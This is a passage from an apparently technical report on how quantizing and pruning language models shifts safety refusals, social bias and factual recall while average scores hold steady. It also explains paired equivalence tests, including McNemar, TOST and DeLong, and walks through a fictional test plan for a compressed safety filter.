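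Prosvirnin and colleagues nonetheless call greater compliance with dangerous prompts the main vulnerability of quantized models. They base this on a second AUROC, which counts words related to going along with a request. It rose by 0.04 to 0.05 at 4 bits in the three ordinary Qwen models, as these words shifted towards the dangerous prompts. Their behavioural results show no matching rise in harmful answers, so the internal change is at most an early warning. Both AUROCs also depend on the word lists and will miss danger that a model represents in other terms.

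In the full models, how well a model recognises dangerous prompts is a poor guide to how often it refuses them. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones almost equally well, but Gemma refuses 96% of the dangerous prompts and Qwen 75%. Gemma also refuses 15% of the harmless prompts, compared with Qwen's 4%. The two models behave like filters with the same AUROC but different thresholds.

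The Qwen model with extra safety training has an AUROC of 0.976, yet the grader marked a third of its answers as harmful. A keyword detector found no refusals, because the model points out that the request is illegal and then offers an alternative. Prosvirnin and colleagues think the grader may mistake some of these alternatives for harmful help. Someone would have to read the answers to check, because the AUROC describes the model before it starts writing.

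## Language models: which groups and which facts change when averages hold

When a compressed language model keeps its average score, the damage is often not greatest for the rarest groups or facts. Pruned X-ray classifiers, by contrast, lost accuracy on rare diseases first. In language models, compression can change answers about men as much as answers about a small minority, and it can erase a larger share of well-known facts than of obscure ones. Most of the evidence comes from tests of social bias, where the overall score is usually the share of answers that match a stereotype.

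### How opposite changes cancel

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten chat models with 50 quantized versions on 13 bias tests. They counted how often the answer to the same question flipped between biased and unbiased. On a test of multi-turn conversations, 21% of answers flipped even where the overall bias score had not changed significantly. That figure may be too high, because another model judged the conversations, and on some open-ended tests only 40 to 55% of the changes it reported were real. On two multiple-choice tests, which need no judge, 13 to 14% of answers flipped.

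The overall score can stay the same because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two groups have 100 questions each, and quantization flips one in ten answers, regardless of what the model answered before.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers before | 20 | 70 | 90 of 200 |
| Become unbiased | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Become stereotyped | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Stereotyped answers after | 26 | 66 | 92 of 200 |

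The overall rate rises only from 45% to 46%, although 20 answers have flipped. Group A's rate rises by six points and group B's falls by four. Group A gets worse only because it started with more unbiased answers that could flip.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, measured shifts of almost exactly this size. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. One of their tests, WinoBias, pairs jobs with pronouns and records how often a model prefers the stereotyped pairing, such as a nurse with "she". When they quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits with OmniQuant, this preference rose by about 6 points for male pronouns and fell by about 4 for female ones, while the overall score barely changed. Removing 15% of the model's layers raised the preference by about 7 points for male pronouns and lowered it by about 9 for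 female ones. Random flips could explain both results, but so could a general shift towards "he", which would strengthen the male stereotypes and weaken the female ones.

Changes for a single job can be far larger. After SparseGPT zeroed two of every four weights in Llama, the preference for the stereotyped pairing fell from 71.9% to 18.8% in sentences about secretaries, but by only 2.2 points overall. Random flips pull a group towards an even split and wouldn't normally push it this far beyond one. But the two percentages are consistent with a group of only 32 sentences, and the uncertainty range for the fall is 14 to 78 points. This was also the largest change among a great many combinations of job, model and method, so it probably overstates the true change. Wu and colleagues' most striking result on another test, a rise of 37.5 points for people with Down's syndrome, is compatible with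 no change.

An ordinary check of text quality would have revealed problems in some of these models. Llama's perplexity was 7.1 before compression, 9.5 after 3-bit OmniQuant, 19.4 after removing 15% of its layers and 43.4 after SparseGPT. The examples are evidence against relying on a steady overall bias score, but much weaker evidence that results for one group can worsen while text quality stays steady.

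Hua and colleagues also report changes for single groups, from 14.1 points less bias for short people to 18.6 points more for men. They describe these as changes within the same model, but the first comes from a model with 14 billion weights and the second from one with 0.5 billion. Averaged over the larger model's quantized versions, bias fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 for men, who are not a rare group in training data. Averaged over all models, it fell by 1.1 points for short people and rose by 1.6 for men.

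### Uncertain answers change most

The full model's uncertainty predicted the flips better than its size did. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty with normalized entropy,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ out of $K$. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. Three options with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 give 0.21, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.94. Answers with an entropy above 0.66 flipped 10 to 20% of the time, and those below 0.33 flipped less than 2% of the time on most tests. On one test the models were almost certain that the right answer was "can't tell", and fewer than 1% of answers flipped.

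Hua and colleagues also trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, and more answers flipped. This suggests that uncertainty is a cause, though the extra training may have changed other things. Lighter rounding led to fewer significant changes in bias scores, with about 2% changing in 8-bit versions compared with 9 to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

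Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, offers a formula for the same idea. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model prefers the unbiased continuation and $\sigma$ the typical amount by which rounding shifts that margin. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the chance of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Each bit removed roughly doubles $\sigma$. With a margin of 1, an increase in $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of a flip from 2% to 16%. With a margin of 3, the chance is still only 0.1%. Small leads made search results change for the same reason.

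The formula does not include a group's rarity. Rarity matters only if the model has narrower margins for rare groups, which may vary between models.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara uses the formula to explain why scores hold steady on some safety tests while other tests show a problem. Safety training directly rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for choosing the unbiased option in a multiple-choice question, so the model probably does both by wide margins. The training rarely rewards leaving stereotypes out of ordinary advice. Ferrara did not measure the margins, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

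To test open-ended answers, Ferrara gave 320 requests in eight languages to versions of Qwen3.6-27B. Some could draw a stereotype without asking for one, as when a French parent asks which areas around Paris a teenager should avoid. Others asked for one directly, such as a request for a joke based on a cliché about Chinese people. Claude Sonnet 5 and a small model from the Qwen family judged the answers.

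| Measure | 5.2 bits per weight | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Ambiguous multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Open-ended answers with a stereotype, according to Claude | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| The same answers, according to the Qwen judge | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

A developer who checked only the first two rows would find no problem in any version. But compression probably didn't cause most of the stereotyping. Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the uncompressed model, so the starting rate is unknown, but the rate was already 23.8% in the most lightly compressed version. When Claude judged answers from five other model families, it found stereotypes in 20 to 30% of them, even in the 8-bit versions. The multiple-choice test missed a weakness that very likely existed before compression.

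Whether compression makes the weakness worse depends on the judge. The rate almost doubled according to the Qwen judge, but according to Claude it rose by 2.9 points and then stayed level. That rise is at most about two standard errors, because the six answers sampled for each prompt tend to agree. A second open-ended test supports a real increase. Between 5.2 and 2.8 bits, the share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% to 23.0% according to Claude and from 3.5% to 21.9% according to the Qwen judge.

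The level also depends on what a judge counts as a stereotype. One user asked for a speech praising colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador, among others, for their dedication. The 1.1-bit model wrote it, and both the Qwen judge and a separate judge of severity counted the praise as a stereotype. So "one answer in four" doesn't mean that one answer in four was offensive. Two independent judges agreed on 85% of answers in a smaller test, which suggests that they usually apply similar standards.

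The results by language do not fit the rarity explanation either. According to Claude, the rate rose with compression in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but stayed flat in English and German. Chinese is one of the main languages of Qwen, a model from a Chinese company.

### Pruned models that stop answering "unknown"

Pruning provides the clearest case of bias changing greatly while a quality score stays steady. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three chat models 12,148 questions that do not give enough context to answer. For example, a question might mention an older and a younger applicant and ask which one is bad with computers, and the right answer is "unknown". They pruned the models with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input and removes those with the lowest scores.

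| Model, half the weights pruned | Rise in perplexity | Stereotyped answers, full | Stereotyped answers, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was a misleading guide to stereotyping here. Mistral's perplexity barely rose, but its stereotyped answers nearly doubled. The other two models had much higher perplexity without giving more stereotyped answers. At 70% sparsity, all three models gave far more stereotyped answers.

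In Mistral, stereotyped answers rose in all five categories, by 17 points for age, 21 for gender, 25 each for race and religion, and 30 for socioeconomic status.

Rath and Maliakkal's figures suggest that pruning made Mistral much more likely to name a person without evidence, but less likely to match the stereotype when it did. Their paper instead describes the pruned model as actively choosing stereotypes. The full model named a person in 39.5% of its answers and said "unknown" in the rest. About 71% of the answers that named a person matched the stereotype. At 70% sparsity, the model named a person in 73.5% of its answers, and 55% of those matched. Gemma and Phi show the same pattern. The change is still harmful because more people face an unfounded judgement, but it affects every group about which the model used to answer "unknown".

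Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested pruning and quantization on Llama-2 and a chat model based on it, in *Beyond Perplexity*. Quantization mostly preserved the overall bias scores, while pruning changed them considerably. The changes differed across protected groups without a clear pattern, which is compatible with the flips that Hua and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues also warn that a lower score is not always an improvement. Heavily pruned models wrote text that automated classifiers rated as less toxic, partly because it was no longer proper language.

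### Common facts can lose a larger share

Wu and colleagues also tested whether compressed models forget obscure facts first. They used PopQA, a set of roughly 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and split the questions into three equal groups by how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page. For each group, they divided the compressed model's accuracy by the full model's to get the share of accuracy it retained.

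Compressed models were still most accurate on common facts, but they usually retained a smaller share of their original accuracy on these than on rarer facts. In 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, they retained a larger share on the rarest third of facts than on average. The differences were small for most 4-bit methods, at most 5.3 points from the average. When pruning removed a fixed number of weights from every small block, retention on the rarest third was 23 to 40 points above the average.

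Part of this may be arithmetic, as with the average precision of rare diseases, but in the opposite direction. Suppose a model answers 45% of common questions and 15% of rare ones correctly. In each group, 10 points come from easy guesses, such as "politician" for anyone's occupation, and the rest come from stored facts. If compression erases half of the stored facts in each group and leaves the guesses alone, the scores fall to 27.5% and 12.5%. The model keeps 61% of its accuracy on common questions and 83% on rare ones, although it lost the same share of stored facts in both groups. Wu and colleagues' scoring does not separate guesses from stored facts.

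The pattern was weaker on a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail. Models retained a larger share of rare facts than of common ones in 82 of 105 combinations, but several quantized models showed the reverse. The safest conclusion is that compression does not reliably erase rare facts first. The results are too mixed to conclude that common facts are especially at risk.

A forgotten fact is also hard to notice. Even 4-bit rounding with GPTQ turned 22% of Llama's correct PopQA answers into wrong ones. After Wu and colleagues adjusted the model's confidence to match its accuracy on other questions, its median confidence in these new errors was still 0.50 for rare facts and 0.60 for common ones. A user who treated low confidence as a warning would miss many of these errors.

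### When compression seems to help a minority

In *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) found cases in which smaller models did better on their worst group. They tested 18 compressed versions of BERT, an older language model with 109 million weights, on three classification tasks. One task was detecting toxic comments, with four groups defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions an identity such as "Muslim" or "female".

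| Version of the toxicity classifier | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 93.0% | 52.2% |
| 8-bit, rounded as it runs | 92.5% | 37.0% |
| 8-bit, rounded in advance | 92.4% | 35.2% |
| 8-bit, trained with rounding | 92.5% | 60.2% |
| Distilled, 4 million weights | 92.0% | 54.3% |

The three 8-bit versions have almost the same average accuracy, but the best of them correctly classifies far more comments in the worst group than the other two do. That group must be one of the two toxic ones, because a failure this large on either group of harmless comments would pull the average well below 92%. Only 11% of the test comments are toxic, so a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would score 88.6%.

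Gee and colleagues suggest that the full model overfits this dataset, learning details of the training comments that do not carry over to new ones, and that a smaller model is less able to do so. A shift in the threshold for flagging comments would explain the figures at least as well. If both toxic groups improved by the same 8 points in the version trained with rounding, then its lower average implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.5 percentage points more of the harmless comments than the full model did. By the same calculation, the version rounded in advance wrongly flagged about 1.5 points fewer. The first version seems to flag more comments of every kind, and the second fewer. A developer might get the same benefit for the minority by lowering the full model's threshold instead of compressing it.

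On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, most compressed versions did worse on the worst group, and their averages usually fell too. But zeroing 40% of the weights raised the worst group's accuracy from 64.1% to 67.3% while lowering the average from 82.6% to 81.8%. A threshold shift explains this result less easily. The third task, sorting US Supreme Court opinions by subject, is weak evidence either way because some of its groups have only three or four test cases.

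### Why rarity is a poor guide

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used several of the same tests, including WinoBias. According to INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute that presents the work, ordinary quantization affected demographic groups about equally and did not substantially change the discrimination already in the full models. It did slightly increase stereotypes in generated text, and it sometimes made a model favour particular groups. This result and the low flip rates at 8 bits suggest that large uneven shifts are mainly a risk of 3-bit rounding, heavy pruning and the less stable 4-bit versions.

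Under those conditions, the groups most at risk are those the full model treats well by a narrow margin, because they receive many good answers that a small disturbance can change. A group that the full model treats badly by a narrow margin may gain, as group B did in the first table. Where fair treatment means answering "unknown", a model that stops doing so can harm both common and rare groups.

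Rarity can narrow the margins, because a model trained on few examples of a group may have less confidence in its answers about that group. That fits the pruned image classifiers, which changed their answers mostly on images where the full model already had low confidence. But a model can also have wide margins on a rare group, for instance after safety training that covers it directly, and narrow margins on common categories such as men or Chinese text. Rarity does reliably keep damage to a group from showing in the average.

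Before compressing a model, a developer can look for narrow margins by comparing the full model's uncertainty across groups on unlabelled questions. This would miss a group for which the model is confidently wrong, and it cannot predict a systematic bias such as a new preference for "he". But it is a better way to choose which groups to test first than counting training examples.

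## An audit of published claims that compression changed nothing

Developers who publish a compressed model often say that its quality has barely changed, citing a small difference in benchmark scores. Singh collected 17 such claims from papers on compression methods, official model cards and vendors' documentation, and checked whether the evidence offered could establish equivalence. Singh excluded one claim because it appeared only as a number in a table. None of the other 16 had an equivalence margin declared in advance. None came with item-level results (records of which questions each model got right) for the tasks it relied on, although three sources had released them for other tasks.

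Ten of the 16 claims described the change only in words such as "negligible". The other six gave a measured result, such as the share of the original score that the compressed model kept. A measured result can't also serve as the limit on acceptable loss, because a developer who measures a loss of 1.5 points and then calls 1.5 points acceptable can never fail the test.

Most of the tests were large enough, and the audit does not show that any claim is false. Five claims came with too little information to assess. The evidence for two of these was a chart without readable numbers, and another reported a score on 250 questions without the full model's score. Of the remaining 11 claims, ten had enough items to test for a two-point margin, and even for a one-point margin. The exception was the GPTQ paper, which had 1,838 items but needed an estimated 2,010. That estimate depends on how many answers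 changed, which no source reported, so Singh used figures from other models.

The main failing was therefore missing information. The 16 claims are not a random sample. Language-model agents extracted the details, and Singh alone settled disagreements between the agents.

### Churn behind a small net change

Item-level results matter because gains on some items cancel losses on others in the overall score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the practice of counting flips in compressed language models, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within two points of the full model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

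Compression changes wrong answers more often than right ones, because the model's top choice usually leads by a narrower margin when it is wrong. Gains can therefore offset most or all of the losses, even though some wrong answers change to other wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, one kind of 4-bit rounding changed 5.0% of Llama-2-70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At these rates, a model that starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If 30 of those 53 become right, accuracy stays the same. Even if only a third do, accuracy falls by just 1.2 points.

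Singh measured the same thing in 1,707 public comparisons, each between a full and a quantized model on one task. Median churn was 12.0%, and the median net change was 2.2 points, about a fifth as large. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, yet in 128 of those the models got different items right. Newer quantized models from one vendor had lower churn than community-made ones from 2023 (4.8% against 13.7%), but their net changes were smaller by the same factor.

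The ratio of five depends on the size of the test. If gains and losses are equally likely, the net change shrinks as the test gets larger, while the churn rate stays the same. At 12% churn, chance alone would give a median net change of 1.7 points on 200 items and 0.2 points on 14,000. Many of Singh's comparisons cover a single MMLU subject. In the most extreme tie, both models answered 85 of 198 geography questions correctly, even though quantization had made 34 correct answers wrong and 34 wrong answers correct. When 68 answers change at random, an exact tie occurs about one time in ten.

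Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, proposed a related measure in July, correctness agreement, which is the share of items that both models get right. It is 51 of 198, or 26%, for the geography questions. Two models with 60% accuracy can have an agreement anywhere from 20% to 60%. Once both accuracies are known, agreement and churn carry the same information:

$$\text{churn}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{full}}+\text{accuracy}_{\text{compressed}}-2\times\text{agreement}.$$

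The measure is sound, but the published results need careful interpretation. In the main example, Vicuna-7B scores 52% both before and after 6-bit quantization, with an agreement of 29.4%. Each question has two options, so 52% is close to guessing, and two unrelated guessers with that accuracy would both be right on 27% of questions. Rababah and colleagues also convert their highest agreement, 68.2%, into a flip rate of 31.8%, which wrongly includes questions that both models missed. The accuracies they report give a flip rate of 15.4%. Some of the full models may also have been run under different conditions from the compressed ones. Llama-3.1-8B drops from 81.1% to 64.2% on science questions at 8 bits and then stays level down to 3 bits, a pattern that rounding would not normally cause.

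### McNemar's test for a difference

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports the paired counts that these tests need. This table compares Llama-3.1-8B with a version that rounds its key-value cache and attention calculations to 8 bits, on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full model right | 9,487 | 1,241 |
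| Full model wrong | 1,042 | 13,512 |

Accuracy fell from 42.43% to 41.65%, a loss of 0.79 points, and churn was 9.0%. McNemar's test (1947) checks whether chance could explain such a loss. It excludes the 22,999 questions that both models got right or both got wrong, since these favour neither model. If compression had not changed the true accuracy, each of the other 2,283 questions would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

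Fair tosses would give about 1,141.5 losses, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2283}/2\approx 23.9$. The observed 1,241 is more than four standard deviations higher. Kübler and colleagues calculate the exact chance of at least that many losses as about 1 in 60,000, so the model almost certainly got worse. McNemar's original version does not ask about the direction of the change. It computes

$$\frac{(1241-1042)^2}{1241+1042}\approx 17.3,$$

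and reports a difference at the usual 5% level when the result exceeds 3.84.

The geography questions had 34 losses and 34 gains, so the statistic is zero. This is the weakest possible evidence of a difference, but it does not establish equivalence.

### Two one-sided tests for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the models differ by at least the margin. To show equivalence with a margin of two points, we must reject both a true loss of two points or more and a true gain of two points or more, using a separate one-sided test at the 5% level for each.

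Both tests need the standard error of the difference in accuracy. Each question contributes −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise, so when the true difference is small the standard error is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{churn}}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0903}{25282}}\approx 0.0019,$$

or 0.19 points. It would be 0.44 points if the two models had answered separate sets of questions.

The observed loss of 0.79 points is 6.4 standard errors below a two-point loss and nearly 15 from a two-point gain. Both distances exceed the required 1.645, so the models are equivalent within two points. They are not equivalent within one point, because 0.79 is only 1.1 standard errors below a one-point loss. The 90% confidence interval for the loss, 0.48 to 1.10 points, leads to the same conclusions because it lies inside the two-point margin but extends beyond one point.

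The compressed model is therefore detectably worse but still equivalent within two points. The geography comparison shows neither a detectable difference nor equivalence, because its 90% interval runs from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 6.9. Most published comparisons are also inconclusive. Among the newer models in Singh's collection, 78% of comparisons could show neither a difference nor equivalence within two points.

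A compressed model can pass the two-point test on its pooled score and still fail it on one benchmark. On the 5,000 hard maths problems in Kübler and colleagues' data, the compressed model lost 448 correct answers and gained 347, a drop of 2.0 points with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 2.9. It would fail the test on these problems alone, though it passes on the pooled score. A software bug forced them to run these problems on one chip instead of eight, but the uncompressed model lost a net 18 answers from the same change, compared with the compressed model's net loss of 101.

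Kübler and colleagues also offer a test for the benchmark with the worst drop. It simulates fair coin tosses for all six benchmarks many times and records how often the largest simulated drop, relative to its uncertainty, is at least as large as the observed one. For a version with 8-bit weights, the pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the model lost 17 correct answers and gained 4, and the worst-drop test gave p = 0.014. With 13 compressed models in the study, one such result could be luck, but a developer would have reason to repeat that benchmark.

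Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, used both kinds of test to compare two compressed models on 542 programming tasks. The smaller model solved 48 tasks that the larger one did not, and the larger one solved 45 that the smaller one did not, so McNemar's test found no significant difference (p = 0.836). The 90% interval ran from 2.4 points worse to 3.5 points better for the smaller model. With a three-point margin, this interval rules out a meaningful deficit for the smaller model but does not establish equivalence in both directions. Patodiya reports choosing the margin after seeing the data, which weakens even the first conclusion.

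### How many items a test needs

A developer can work out the size of the test in advance from the margin and the expected churn. Suppose the true difference is zero. To pass a one-sided test, the result has to fall at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin. Leaving room for another 0.842 standard errors of bad luck gives the test an 80% chance of passing. The margin therefore has to equal $1.645+0.842$ standard errors, and solving for the number of items gives

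$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times\text{churn}}{\text{margin}^2}.$$

With 12% churn and a two-point margin, the required number of items is about 6.18 × 0.12 / 0.0004, or 1,855 in Singh's unrounded calculation. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the requirement to 7,420.

These figures are too low. Singh describes them as giving an 80% chance of certifying equivalence, but that is the chance of passing each of the two one-sided tests. The chance of passing both is only 60%. Raising it to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which increases the requirements to 2,570 and about 10,280 items. The original formula is right for a developer who only wants to rule out a loss.

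The second problem is the assumption that the true difference is zero. If compression actually lowers the score by one point, the true loss is only one point below a two-point margin, and the test needs roughly 7,400 items. The number of items needed grows without limit as the true loss approaches two points.

Harder benchmarks do not necessarily need more items. GPQA is harder than MMLU, but its typical churn in Singh's collection is 4.8%, compared with 14.0% for MMLU, so a two-point margin requires 749 items on GPQA and 2,164 on MMLU. A claim about a rare subgroup needs the full number of items from that subgroup alone.

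### Changes that happen without compression

Kübler and colleagues object that Dutta and colleagues had no baseline for flips. An uncompressed language model's answers can also change, because computers round the results of 16-bit arithmetic and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can vary with the chip, the software or how requests are grouped.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Churn | Net change in accuracy (points) | Chance of at least this many losses if accuracy is unchanged |
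|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Full model on another type of chip | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache and attention | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |

The two 8-bit versions have almost the same churn, but only one lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that developers should test for a loss of accuracy rather than set a limit on churn. That is right for judging whether the model got worse on average, but safety also depends on which answers changed. The 1,095 losses behind the gain of 0.04 points would be a problem if they were concentrated in one kind of medical question, and only item-level results can show whether they were.

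The baseline has to come from the same task, because nearly all the changes in the repeated run were on the maths problems, where churn was 6.6%. The scoring method must also stay fixed. In one of Singh's tests, switching between two standard ways of extracting the final answer from the same output moved a model's maths score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Compression itself varies between runs. GPTQ and AWQ both use a sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights, and Singh found that drawing a new sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. An equivalence result therefore applies only to the compressed file that was tested, not to every file made with the same method.

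Dutta and colleagues have some evidence that churn predicts visible damage. They asked GPT-4 to grade written answers to 80 two-part questions. After quantization, Llama-2-70B's mean grade fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, although its benchmark accuracy barely changed. But some smaller models' grades rose, and Dutta and colleagues call flips "only a warning".

Developers sometimes report the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and compressed models' outputs instead of counting changed answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares 802 compressed or otherwise altered configurations. At the same divergence, fewer word choices changed on maths problems than on ordinary text, so a low divergence on one kind of text does not show how many word choices will change on another.

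### Paired tests for AUROC

A declared margin and a 90% interval also work for AUROC, but McNemar's test and the sample-size formula do not. Those two methods require each item to be scored as right or wrong, whereas AUROC is computed by comparing pairs of items, and each item belongs to many pairs.

DeLong's test, the standard paired test for AUROC, turns the pairs back into one number per item. For each harmful request, it takes the share of harmless requests that score lower. For each harmless request, it takes the share of harmful requests that score higher. It does this for both models and finds how much each request's share changed. If $D_+$ stands for the changes among $P$ harmful requests and $D_-$ for those among $N$ harmless ones, the standard error of the change in AUROC is

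$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D_+)}{P}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D_-)}{N}}.$$

In the first safety filter example, which has six requests, suppose compression moves the second harmful request above the first harmless one. AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.78. The share of harmless requests ranked below that harmful request rises by 1/3, and the shares for the other two harmful requests stay the same. Similarly, the share of harmful requests ranked above a harmless request rises by 1/3 for one harmless request and stays the same for the other two. The variance of these changes is 1/27 in each group, so the standard error of the rise in AUROC is 0.16, which is larger than the rise of 0.11.

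A paired bootstrap gives a similar interval by simulation. It draws harmful and harmless requests at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and keeps both models' scores for each request. It then computes the difference in AUROC and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 90% of the differences. If a patient contributes several scans, the bootstrap has to draw patients rather than scans. The same procedure works for average precision, and for nDCG@10 if it draws whole queries. Singh recommends paired resampling for scores that are not averages over items, with simulation to find the sample size, but has not tested this on real data.

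Even an equivalence test can miss a failure on a rare kind of harm if it compares only overall AUROC. The earlier filter, which could no longer recognise one rare kind of harm, would still pass with a margin of 0.02.

These tests also cannot cover behaviour that the benchmark leaves out. Many of the claims in Singh's audit rely on exam questions, everyday reasoning and school maths. Certifying those scores would not show whether a model had stopped refusing some requests, as Kadadekar's quantized chat models did.

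## A test plan for one compressed safety filter

A developer who claims that a compressed filter is as safe as the full one needs several tests, because each one leaves gaps. This section follows one filter through the whole sequence. The company, filter, costs and test results are fictional.

The company runs a chat service that receives 3 million requests a month. One request in 100 is harmful, and 1% of those, about 300 a month, ask for help poisoning somebody. The full filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. The company compresses the filter by rounding its weights to 4 bits, and the AUROC is 0.995 both before and after.

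### A limit for each group

Before testing, the company writes down what the compressed filter has to achieve.

| Behaviour | Group | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests let through | All | At most two points more than the full filter |
| Harmful requests let through | Poisoning | Below 1% |
| Harmless requests blocked | All | Below 2% |
| Harmless requests blocked | Ordinary questions about medicines and poisons | Below 5% |

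A two-point limit allows 600 more of the 30,000 harmful requests to get through each month, while 1% of the poisoning requests is three. People have to judge whether those numbers are acceptable, because a statistical test can't show that. Writing the limits before the test stops the company from picking ones the filter happens to meet, but the limits don't cover groups that nobody thought to list.

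### A new threshold

The company collects 5,000 harmless requests that were not used to build or compress the filter. At the old threshold of 0.5, the compressed filter blocks only 45 of them, or 0.9%. Its scores have probably shifted downwards, so it is likely to miss more harmful requests too.

The company can lower the threshold to 0.44, where the filter blocks 83 of the 5,000 requests. It can't go up to 100 blocked requests, which would be exactly 2%, because it needs room for sampling error. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of this size would contain 83 or fewer blocked requests less than 5% of the time.

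This limits false alarms only on average. If ordinary questions about medicines and poisons make up 2% of harmless requests, the sample contains about 100 of them. The filter could block 40 of those and still stay within the overall limit of 83.

Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, discuss the same gap in a more general guarantee. They prune language models that sort texts into categories, then have each model output a list of possible labels that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. They freeze the pruned model and compute a score for each of about 1,024 fresh examples, which is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. With 1,024 scores, the cutoff is the 923rd smallest, and the list for a new text includes every label that scores at or below it. The score for a new text's right label is equally likely to fall in any of the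 1,025 positions among the old scores, so that label makes the list at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee holds for any pruned model, however bad. One tested model, with half its weights removed, picked the right label out of 14 only 31% of the time. Its lists still contained the right label 90.1% of the time, because they held an average of 11.2 of the 14 labels.

Like the bound for search results, this guarantee holds only across all cases combined, so if a group makes up 1% of cases, every list for that group could leave out the right label. Shihab and colleagues warn that such coverage "is not subgroup, conditional, or harm-weighted coverage" and recommend auditing each relevant subgroup. A developer can compute a separate cutoff from one group's examples, but a 99% guarantee then requires at least 99 examples from that group. With fewer, the lists must include every label to meet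 the guarantee.

### Counting misses in a rare group

A random sample of 2,000 harmful requests contains roughly 20 about poisoning. In the company's sample, both filters catch all 20, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 14% on poisoning requests.

To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1% of poisoning requests, the company needs to test 299 of them and find no misses, just as a 1% false alarm budget took 299 harmless cases. If poisoning requests make up 1% of harmful requests, getting 299 by random sampling would take about 29,900 harmful requests, a month of the company's harmful traffic. Somebody would first have to find those harmful requests among 3 million requests.

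A good filter can easily fail a test that allows no misses. Allowing a few misses requires more test cases but makes a good filter more likely to pass.

| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% | nearly 100% |

Bounding the difference between the two filters takes even more data. The equivalence formula gave 1,855 items for a two-point margin at 12% churn. For a claim about poisoning, all 1,855 would have to be poisoning requests, and a random sample would need 185,500 harmful requests, or about six months' worth, to include that many.

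The company instead gathers 773 poisoning requests directly and allows the filter to miss up to three. It also collects 500 ordinary questions about medicines and poisons. The filter may block at most 16 of these if the test is to show a block rate below 5%.

| Group | Cases | Full filter | Compressed filter | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests | 2,000 | 100 missed | 106 missed | Yes |
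| Poisoning | 773 | 2 missed | 9 missed | No |
| Ordinary questions about medicines and poisons | 500 | 12 blocked | 14 blocked | Yes |

The compressed filter fails on the rare group, although its AUROC and its overall miss rate are almost the same as before.

### Where the rare cases come from

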